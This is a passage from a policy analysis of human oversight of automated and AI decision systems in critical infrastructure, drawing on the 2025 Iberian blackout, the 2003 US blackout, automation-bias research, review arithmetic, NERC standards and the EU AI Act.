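When the first oscillation began at 12:03, it was already too late to start the gas plant. If ordered then, it would have been working at 13:33, an hour after the collapse. Staff would have had to place the order by about 11:00, based on variations that looked ordinary. In its report, Red Eléctrica says that nothing significant happened before noon, a conclusion that suits the company. It also describes a possible "prelude" between 11:04 and 11:09, when railway transformers at two substations disconnected as the voltage rose. Even an order at 11:09 would have been about six minutes too late.

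Staff had their best opportunity to act in the ten minutes from 12:22. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) states that only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and that staff could not connect the rest in time because manual switching required processing time. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade.

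In hindsight, the staff should have connected more reactors sooner. But the danger over the previous 20 minutes had been low voltage, and extra reactors would have been a liability if a third oscillation had occurred. Spain's upper limit was 435 kV, and the voltage near Granada was only about 418 kV when the transformer disconnected, so an alarm set at the legal limit would not have sounded until the cascade was under way. The staff had minutes to act but no clear sign that they needed to, so the delay in noticing the problem may have mattered as much as the time taken to switch in the reactors.

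Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors worked correctly but could not make up for power stations that failed to control voltage dynamically. This is right for the last minute. The final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, found manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise. The argument is weaker for the ten minutes before, when reactors were available and people had time to switch them. In its response to the final report, quoted in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the company insisted that it "did not fail".

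### What automation could have changed

The panel recommended that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. A simple device that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a preset level would remove nearly all the time operators need to notice, diagnose and decide. This would probably have helped most during the minute before Granada. Once relays start disconnecting plants, reactors may not be enough. In two of the cascades that Albustami and Taha simulated, fast-switching reactors could not prevent the trips by themselves, but changing the reactive power of the wind and solar plants could.

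Their own proposal would give the control room an earlier warning. The software uses the present state of the grid to calculate which single events, such as a plant cutting its output, would push relays past their limits. On a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, it flagged the dangerous cut in output before the voltage rose. It also flagged all 33 other events that full simulation showed to be dangerous, and at least 11 harmless ones.

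The calculation took 220 seconds on one processor core. A run started at 12:32:00 would have finished more than two minutes after the blackout, but one started at 12:22 could have left staff about six minutes to connect reactors. These results come from a model grid whose relay settings were well known. Real settings are often uncertain, and in the simulations a small uncertainty about them left the software unable to confirm the safety of nearly all the events it had otherwise found safe.

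Automation also made the blackout worse. Overvoltage relays disconnected generators to protect them, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. At least ten of the disconnections did not comply with requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Some plants disconnected at too low a voltage, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

The automatic emergency scheme did not help either. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which is the right remedy for a shortage of generation. It worked as designed, but the original problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers raises the voltage further.

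People controlled those last 27 seconds through settings and rules they had chosen months or years earlier. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV but required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left no margin between normal operation and disconnection. When a process is too fast for live oversight, the people who choose and check the settings need at least as much scrutiny as the people on shift.

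### Oldsmar and the slower pace of water

The time available for a person to intervene can differ widely from case to case. On 5 February 2021, an employee at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor moving on a control screen as the setting for sodium hydroxide rose from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, makes water less acidic, but large amounts cause burns. The employee restored the setting almost at once.

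The county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, described the event as an intrusion through remote-access software. He said other checks would have caught the change before the water reached customers, which would have taken 24 to 36 hours. Even if the employee had needed an hour to notice the change and another to decide what to do, the response would have used less than a tenth of that time.

There may have been no intruder. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who was Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" and attributed it to an employee's error. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

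Doubt about who changed the setting does not affect the time available to respond, since water moves through tanks and pipes at the same speed either way, but it weakens the event as evidence that people notice trouble. If the employee at the screen made the change by accident, the person who caught the error was the one best placed to know about it. Someone overseeing an automated dosing controller might see only a changed number, with no moving cursor.

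A slow process can also hide an error for a long time. If the first visible sign is a reading from a downstream sensor, some of the 24 hours will have passed before anyone can notice. A limit in the controller that rejects any setting far outside the normal range is an inexpensive protection. No plausible treatment need calls for a hundredfold increase in lye, so nobody needs to be able to order one with a single entry.

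### SB 833's exception

SB 833 makes an exception where prior approval would be "substantially disruptive". This test doesn't measure whether a person can respond in time, so it can exempt decisions that someone has time to review or require approval for decisions that must be made too quickly for human review.

Each maintenance request leaves hours for a decision, so the time available is no reason to drop human approval. Reviewing several hundred requests a night might well cause delays and tie up staff, so the agency needs more reviewers or a rule that sends only the riskier requests to a person.

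Automatic shunt reactors present the opposite problem. On an ordinary day, a person can approve each switching operation without disrupting anything, and Spain ran its reactors manually. An agency applying the bill's wording could therefore reasonably have concluded that the exception did not apply and kept the manual approval, which would have delayed switching in the one minute when speed mattered.

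The exception would rightly have exempted protective relays from approval. But the bill still required real-time monitoring, which could not have prevented a bad relay operation, and it did not require anyone to check a relay's settings before the relay went into service.

A better exception would make the agency write down the time available for each type of action and compare it with response times measured in drills. If people can respond in time and the workload is manageable, a person should approve the action or have a chance to veto it. Otherwise, the agency should have to show that engineers have set and tested limits on what the system can do, that a fallback mode takes over automatically when those limits fail, and that somebody reviews what happened. The agency should also have to make the comparison for the worst hour it can foresee, because a comparison based on an ordinary day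 in Spain would have shown no need to automate the reactors.

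## Whether a person can catch the machine's errors

A control-room operator who has ten minutes to stop a bad command still has to realise that it is bad. Laws on human oversight mostly assume that operators can do this. Psychologists have been testing this ability for decades, usually with students in simulators, and the results depend heavily on the task and the person doing it.

### What automation leaves to people

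In the classic paper on this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest. That includes the hardest cases, because situations nobody could specify in advance tend to be unusual. People must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automatic controller. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. These skills fade with disuse, so someone who has spent years watching a controller may handle the plant like a beginner. People also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process.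 Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for this, and the plant is probably already running abnormally.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making staff keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

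A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a water main leaks, the controller may run the pump harder, and the pressure on the operator's screen stays normal until the pump reaches its limit.

Even an attentive person may be unable to check a computer's decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But the company may have bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

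Bainbridge called monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible", which is too strong. The evidence came from an experiment by Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a pointer for two hours and signalled its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell mostly early in the session, and they still caught roughly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. A person with that detection rate would be a useful backup on a chlorine supply but a poor sole safeguard.

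The argument also applies more to supervisory control than to prior approval, because deciding on hundreds of maintenance requests keeps a person in practice in a way that watching a voltage controller that fails every two years does not.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less because it has worked well.

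Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking people to judge a case alone, then showing them wrong advice and counting how often they abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, explains that this method separates the machine's influence from other sources of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants identified an object, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

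These low rates may not hold in a control room, because the participants had formed an opinion before they saw the advice, which a person approving ready-made recommendations often has not. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A control room that lets operators accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it therefore risks leaving errors uncorrected. The experiment supports the condition in the April version of SB 1011 that would have prohibited workflows that made rejection impractical.

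More recent reviews suggest that older experiments exaggerated the problem for experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the few studies that found bias under the same conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies gave online crowd workers tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

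Control-room operators resemble the experts more than the crowd workers, at least at first. After several hundred routine approvals, they may start to work more like the crowd workers, who are paid by the task.

Reliance on advice can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises research in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An operating company that tests its reviewers only in the first month could therefore get a misleading result in either direction.

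### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as software does more of a task or takes over its later stages, such as choosing an action. The "lumberjack effect" means that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

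The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments. In each, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and compared that ranking with the ranking of people's results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. It averaged +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the task manually.

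The trade-off was much steeper in experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also helps choose an action. Across six of these, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. If this holds in control rooms, a tool that flags a suspicious maintenance request is safer to rely on than one that names the circuit breaker to open, even if a person approves every recommendation.

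That condition is very uncertain, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. The method also ranked results by statistical significance, so it does not show how much worse people became.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Their awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

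Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer support kept working, and good support could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. The experimenters measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

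The reply is right about the valve, so the nuclear result is weak evidence on whether crews can catch the software's mistakes. But the student experiments are still not good evidence about licensed crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

### AI advice in simulated control rooms

Newer experiments that give operators AI advice have much the same gap. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues studied 47 people running a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended a procedure with specific settings. Participants with the AI appeared to perceive a lower workload and have better awareness of the plant. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier nuclear experiment in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer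 errors and took 25% less time to decide with a support system.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a formaldehyde plant simulator with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They formed four groups of 23:

- standard alarms and paper procedures
- filtered alarms, with paper procedures
- filtered alarms and on-screen procedures
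- filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI adviser

The last two groups differ only in the AI, so comparing them isolates its effect better than comparing old and new control rooms would. Each participant faced a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply with a slow backup, and a reactor that was starting to overheat. In the reactor scenario, they had to prevent a shutdown for 18 minutes amid a flood of alarms.

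In all three scenarios, the plant failed and the adviser was meant to help. Such experiments can show whether good advice helps people deal with a fault, but not whether they would reject bad advice. An experiment that gave some participants a plausible but dangerous recommendation would be more useful to a regulator than another test of good advice.

There is less evidence from power grids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". One early tool, GridOptions, gives operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose, but the description of it does not include a trial of how often operators choose a bad plan.

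*Novices as models of expert operators*, which reports work at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that students can stand in for experts when researchers are looking for workload problems. Students are less suitable for testing Bainbridge's claim about fading skills, because they don't have years of manual experience to lose.

### How long drivers take to respond

Driving provides the best measurements of how quickly people take over from automation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

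Comparisons within the same studies show what changes the time:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Audible warning instead of a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and audible warnings come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers given more time respond more slowly, but they may use the extra seconds to check their mirrors and understand the situation, so the delay is not necessarily bad. A fast response can also be dangerous, for example if the driver swerves violently.

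The second-takeover result suggests that the overall average is optimistic. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the takeover times probably came from drivers who had just practised. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year would probably be even slower than the participants were on their first takeover.

The average also leaves out drivers who never reacted, because they have no takeover time, although they are the ones most likely to crash. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, where a crash cannot injure anyone. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, which is what a regulator would be doing if it took 2.72 seconds as the time a driver needs.

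Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road while a partly automated car was steering, and others did not.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies assume. The policies can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security and making it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the human overseer instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

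Green proposed "institutional oversight" as the alternative. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency adopted the system. In later comments on Google's automated account bans, Green said oversight is also difficult because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

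The argument fits SB 833 well. The bill required trained staff, real-time monitoring and approvals, but it did not require a test of whether the staff could find an error, so an agency could have complied fully even if its reviewer approved everything.

It fits less well where a person can check the answer. Many government algorithms make predictions about people, and even experts may disagree about the right decision. Engineers can calculate whether a switching action would overload a power line, so a reviewer with a second, independent calculation could do much better than a judge looking at a risk score.

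Green's evidence that people are poor overseers does not show that removing them would be better, since someone who misses three errors in ten still catches seven. The more serious charge is that organisations accept worse systems because they expect a person to review the decisions. Whether that harm outweighs the benefit of review depends on how good the reviewer is and how much worse the system becomes.

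### Training, displays and selective review

Training helps people with failures they have practised. A single earlier takeover made the next one about a second faster, a large gain when the average is 2.72 seconds. Bainbridge recommended simulator practice or a short period of manual control in each shift, and suggested that the most reliable systems might need the most training because their staff see so few real failures. But staff cannot rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, so training also has to teach general ways of diagnosing trouble.

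Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that displays showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. A further experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedures by itself, which is closer to what AI agents do.

Explanations can make people rely too much on a system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about AI software that audits code, notes in a summary of research on human users that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. For a switching adviser, a table of each line's expected load and limit would therefore probably help more than a fluent paragraph about why the switch is safe.

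Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but they then do all the work they would have done without the software, plus the comparison. Bainbridge described an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

Another approach is to let the software narrow the choices. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), participants playing a game about containing a forest fire made better decisions when AI limited the moves they could choose from. A person choosing from three moves has to think a little more than a person approving one, but cannot choose a good move that the software has left out.

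Under selective review, the software carries out routine actions and refers an action to a person when it is uncertain or when a mistake would be especially serious. People review fewer cases and have more time for each, which addresses Green's complaint about workload. But this depends on the software detecting when it might be wrong, since no one reviews a routine action that it gets wrong with high confidence.

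### When review makes results worse

Suppose a system proposes 400 actions a day, of which 0.5% are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the sound ones. The system then produces 2 wrong actions and 398 sound ones, and the daily results are:

- errors that pass: 2 × 0.30 = 0.6
- errors caught: 2 × 0.70 = 1.4
- sound actions blocked: 398 × 0.02 = 7.96

The reviewer prevents most of the errors but blocks almost six sound actions for each error caught. This happens even with a fairly good reviewer, because there are 199 sound actions for every wrong one.

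Review is worthwhile if an error that goes through does more than 7.96 ÷ 1.4, or about 5.7, times as much harm as blocking a sound action. This leaves aside the reviewer's wages and assumes that a caught error does no harm. The last column of this table gives the break-even ratio for other rates.

| Case | Wrong actions a day | Errors that pass | Sound actions blocked | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
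| Original example | 2 | 0.6 | 7.96 | 5.7 |
| Tired reviewer: catches 30% | 2 | 1.4 | 7.96 | 13.3 |
| Nervous reviewer: catches 90%, rejects 10% of sound actions | 2 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 22.1 |
| Worse system: 5% wrong | 20 | 6 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Better system: 0.05% wrong | 0.2 | 0.06 | 8.0 | 57.1 |

Review is most useful when the system makes many errors. With the better system, the reviewer would see one error every five days, and the work on vigilance suggests that the catch rate would fall. If it fell to 30%, the break-even ratio would rise to about 133.

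For next-day maintenance requests, even a high ratio may be acceptable, because blocking a sound request usually delays a repair, while approving a bad one could overload a line and cut off thousands of customers. In emergency voltage control, however, blocking a necessary command can be as harmful as carrying out a wrong one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the original reviewer raises the number of harmful outcomes from 2 a day to about 8.6.

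Selective review can improve these figures considerably. Reviewing all 400 actions in an eight-hour shift leaves 72 seconds for each, whereas reviewing 40 leaves 12 minutes. Suppose the software flags 40 actions that include 80% of its errors, and the extra time raises the reviewer's catch rate to 90%. About 0.56 errors a day would pass, slightly fewer than under full review, and the reviewer would block only 0.77 sound actions. But if the software flagged only half of its errors, 1.1 would pass. At a 90% catch rate, selective review lets fewer errors through than full review only if the software flags more than about 78% of its errors.

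The same arithmetic supports Green's warning about worse systems. A company might accept software with a 2% error rate because a person will check everything. The software would produce 8 wrong actions a day, and a reviewer who caught 70% of them would let 2.4 through. The original system would produce 2 with nobody checking it. To know whether it was making this mistake, the company would need its reviewers' real catch rate, which it could estimate by planting errors in drills.

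## Setting up the oversight and testing it

An operating company has to give reviewers authority, staffing and tools before it tests them by planting errors in drills, because the drills measure how many mistakes reviewers catch with what they have. On 14 August 2003, control-room operators in Ohio had the authority to prevent a blackout and about an hour to do so. They did not act, because their alarm system had failed and nothing on their screens showed the failure.

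### The silent alarms of 2003

Operators at FirstEnergy, a utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, received no new alarms after 14:14 and did not begin to suspect a fault for more than 90 minutes, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada.

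During that time, three 345 kV lines tripped after touching overgrown trees. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* lists the trips at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three lines were within their emergency ratings when they tripped. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated power, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and the load on the third exceeded its normal rating before it tripped. The wider collapse began shortly before 16:06 and left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

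The operators had other clues. Staff at a nuclear plant and at FirstEnergy's eastern control centre phoned to ask about possible line trips. A neighbouring utility reported that a shared line had tripped and reclosed at 14:27, but the operator who took the call dismissed the report without investigating why it disagreed with his tools. Technicians were working on the failed servers from 14:54, but investigators found no sign that they told the control room. The technicians did not know the alarms were down until an operator told them at 15:42.

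MISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, was a second overseer. It received the change in breaker status when the first line tripped, but its software did not link that change to the loss of a line, and its staff discovered the trip only that evening.

NERC's report called the FirstEnergy operators "complicit" for not recognising the failure. This is harsh for the first half hour, when a failed alarm system looked the same as one with nothing to report, but fairer after the phone calls began. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that operators at four organisations had the authority to cut off customers to save the grid. None did so, because they did not know or understand enough about the grid's condition.

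According to FERC, the US energy regulator, the task force urged NERC to have operators trained to recognise "abnormal automation system activity". A later NERC standard, TOP-010, took a more reliable approach by requiring a separate monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. An AI system that warns a control room needs a similar monitor, because people are bad at noticing that warnings have stopped.

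### Authority to override

NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires the company running a transmission grid to act to keep it reliable. Power stations and local distributors must follow the company's instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. The company must also give its control-room operators the authority to approve planned maintenance of their monitoring tools. This would stop a technician from taking down an AI adviser for a scheduled update during a heatwave without asking them. It would not have covered the unplanned server repair of 2003.

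Operators who have a duty to act can still be punished if they turn out to be wrong. After the 2003 blackout, investigators recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. US nuclear rules address a similar problem by letting a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if the step is immediately needed to protect the public and a licensed senior operator approves it.

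The written authority to override an automated decision system can be short. It should name the positions that may reject an output or suspend the system, state that they need no permission to do so, and rule out discipline for a mistaken override made in good faith. Otherwise operators have an incentive to leave a faulty system running, because they can blame the software for the result but would have to explain themselves to a manager if they suspended a system that was working properly.

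### Enough qualified staff

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires a certified operator in every real-time position that controls the high-voltage grid. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position. NERC classes any failure to staff a position this way as severe. The transmission certificate covers transmission operations, emergencies, system operations, protection and control, and voltage. It has no area for supervising automated systems, although an examiner could fit some of that under protection and control.

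Certification is general, so a separate NERC standard, *Operations Personnel Training*, requires each company to train its operators for their particular jobs. The company must list the tasks its operators perform in real time and review the list every year. It must verify at least once that each person can do each assigned task, and again within six months of adding or changing a task. Companies responsible for the most critical grid limits must also give emergency training on a simulator.

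This standard is a good template for AI oversight, because a company could add "detect and reject a wrong switching recommendation" to its list of tasks and then have to check that people can do it. But six months is too long to wait when the new task is supervising software that is already running. The standard also sets no minimum amount of practice, whereas NERC's *Operating Personnel Training* (2005), which it replaced, required at least five days a year of training and drills with realistic emergencies.

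Staffing levels are harder to regulate than qualifications. US nuclear rules set a minimum of two senior operators and two operators for a single running reactor. The last version of California's SB 1011 would have left staffing levels to the utilities commission, requiring it to ensure staffing "sufficient to support a meaningful human review", according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee.

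The number of remote assistants that a fleet of driverless cars needs depends on the worst hour. A car that meets something it cannot interpret can ask an assistant for help, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around. Waymo, the largest American operator, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. California's testing rules have long required companies to monitor each driverless car continuously, but they don't set a ratio of staff to cars.

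Suppose 100 cars each ask for help once every two hours, at random, and a request takes two minutes on average. That makes 100 minutes of work an hour. Two assistants could do it in theory, but standard queueing formulas give these waits:

| Assistants | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 56% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 42% | 5 seconds |

Many cars can ask for help at once, so it is risky to cut one of the four assistants because they look idle for more than half the shift. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some asked for confirmation first. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. In the example, if every car asked once every ten minutes, the company would need 20 assistants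 just to keep up. Since nobody will keep 16 spare people on shift for this, the cars must be able to get out of the way without help.

### Displays that show the true state

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, but a light in the control room indicated that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. An AI controller's screen can mislead in the same way if it shows the pump speed the software ordered instead of the measured flow.

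After the accident, US regulators made plants review their control rooms, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now judges new designs by a standard method, NUREG-0711. The designer first decides which functions belong to people and which to machines, then analyses the tasks and uses that analysis to develop the displays, procedures and training. Finally, crews run realistic scenarios on a simulator, and the designer has to fix the serious problems they expose. The simulator step is the most useful to copy because it tests the people and the equipment together, but it is expensive, and a small water company could only manage a reduced version.

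*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) applies similar ideas to AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The agencies want the AI's performance to appear on the screens operators already use. They also recommend training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses.

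That second recommendation is better than relying on the software's explanations of itself, because a separate flow meter is easier to trust. The agencies encourage explainable AI but accept that it is unclear whether the techniques are adequate for industrial control.

### Alarms people can handle

NERC's *Reliability Coordination* requires regional coordinators to have monitoring systems that emphasise alarm management, but it gives no figure for how many alarms are too many. The process industries do have figures, mainly from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

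An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, according to definitions published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The control-system vendor Emerson gives typical limits, many of them copied from EEMUA's guide:

| Measure, for each operator | Target | Action limit |
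|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Alarms an hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

ABB, another vendor, quotes a stricter EEMUA figure of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation. After a major upset, the limit is ten alarms in the first ten minutes. About 5% of alarms should be high priority and 15% medium.

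An experiment described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* suggests that the limits leave some slack. Professional operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, and a queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes. At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms take 13 minutes, while ten take a little over four, which leaves the operator time to run the plant.

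An average can hide periods with too many alarms. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the example of a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, under the action limit of 18, but had long periods when the rate was unacceptable. The limits also don't detect missing alarms. FirstEnergy's failed alarm system would have met every target in the table on the afternoon of the blackout.

Any warnings an AI system adds count toward the hourly target. Six an hour would use half of it, leaving the other half for the existing equipment. CISA and its partners therefore advise owners to compare the expected number of false warnings with the number of true ones.

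### A fallback people have practised

The same guidance recommends having a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and setting in advance how poor performance must get before the AI hands over control. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would then need, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

NERC's standard EOP-008 requires a grid company to have a plan for moving to backup facilities within two hours if it loses its control centre. The company must test the plan once a year, recording how long the move takes and then running on the backup for at least two continuous hours. An operating company could test its fallback for software in the same way, by switching off its AI adviser every year and working without it for a shift.

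A group of American states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi publishes shared design standards for water works, which include a policy on treatment plants that run with nobody on site. Under the policy, such a plant must shut down automatically on any major alarm and must not restart by itself. Staff must be able to operate every treatment function manually, and the control system must have a built-in way to test the alarms. The policy predates modern AI and does not need to mention it, because a plant that doses too much chlorine should stop whether the cause is a neural network or a stuck valve.

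Stopping is a safe fallback for a water works with a full tank, but it may not be for a voltage controller, because a grid keeps running after its controller stops. The fallback then has to be another controller, probably a simple one with fixed rules, and somebody must keep its settings up to date as the grid changes.

### Logs and changes to the model

To reconstruct a failure, a company needs to know what data the system received, what it recommended, which version was running and what the person did. CISA and its partners recommend logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the log to distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines. The log should also record how long the reviewer had the recommendation on screen, because someone who approves it after two seconds probably hasn't reviewed it.

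Control over changes is the weakest of these arrangements at present. NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software on important computers and to authorise any departures from it. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model and alter its recommendations without changing anything in that baseline. A vendor may also switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new source of data. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells help with such problems, but the gap is real, because a model that runs on the vendor's servers can change without any change to the utility's own computers.

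The first step is to list the AI tools in use, since a company cannot control changes to a tool it does not know it has. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's regulators, for their 2026 audit, gave utilities 60 days to list their uses of AI and told them to disclose their policies and procedures for it. The next step is to set terms in vendor contracts. The CISA guidance advises owners to have vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and to keep control over which AI features are turned on.

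A company could go further and test every new version on a fixed set of past cases, including every case an earlier version got wrong, before accepting it. A named engineer would then approve the change, and the company would keep the old version available so it could switch back quickly. This would delay some security fixes, so the rule needs a faster route for urgent ones. Reviewers also need to know about the change, because they may have learned to watch for mistakes the new version no longer makes.

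### What the AI Act asks of each side

The EU's AI Act covers many of these arrangements in general terms and divides responsibility for them between the provider and the operating company. Its high-risk rules apply to critical infrastructure from December 2027.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the oversight measures into the product, or identify measures for the operating company to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

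- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Under Article 26, the operating company must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

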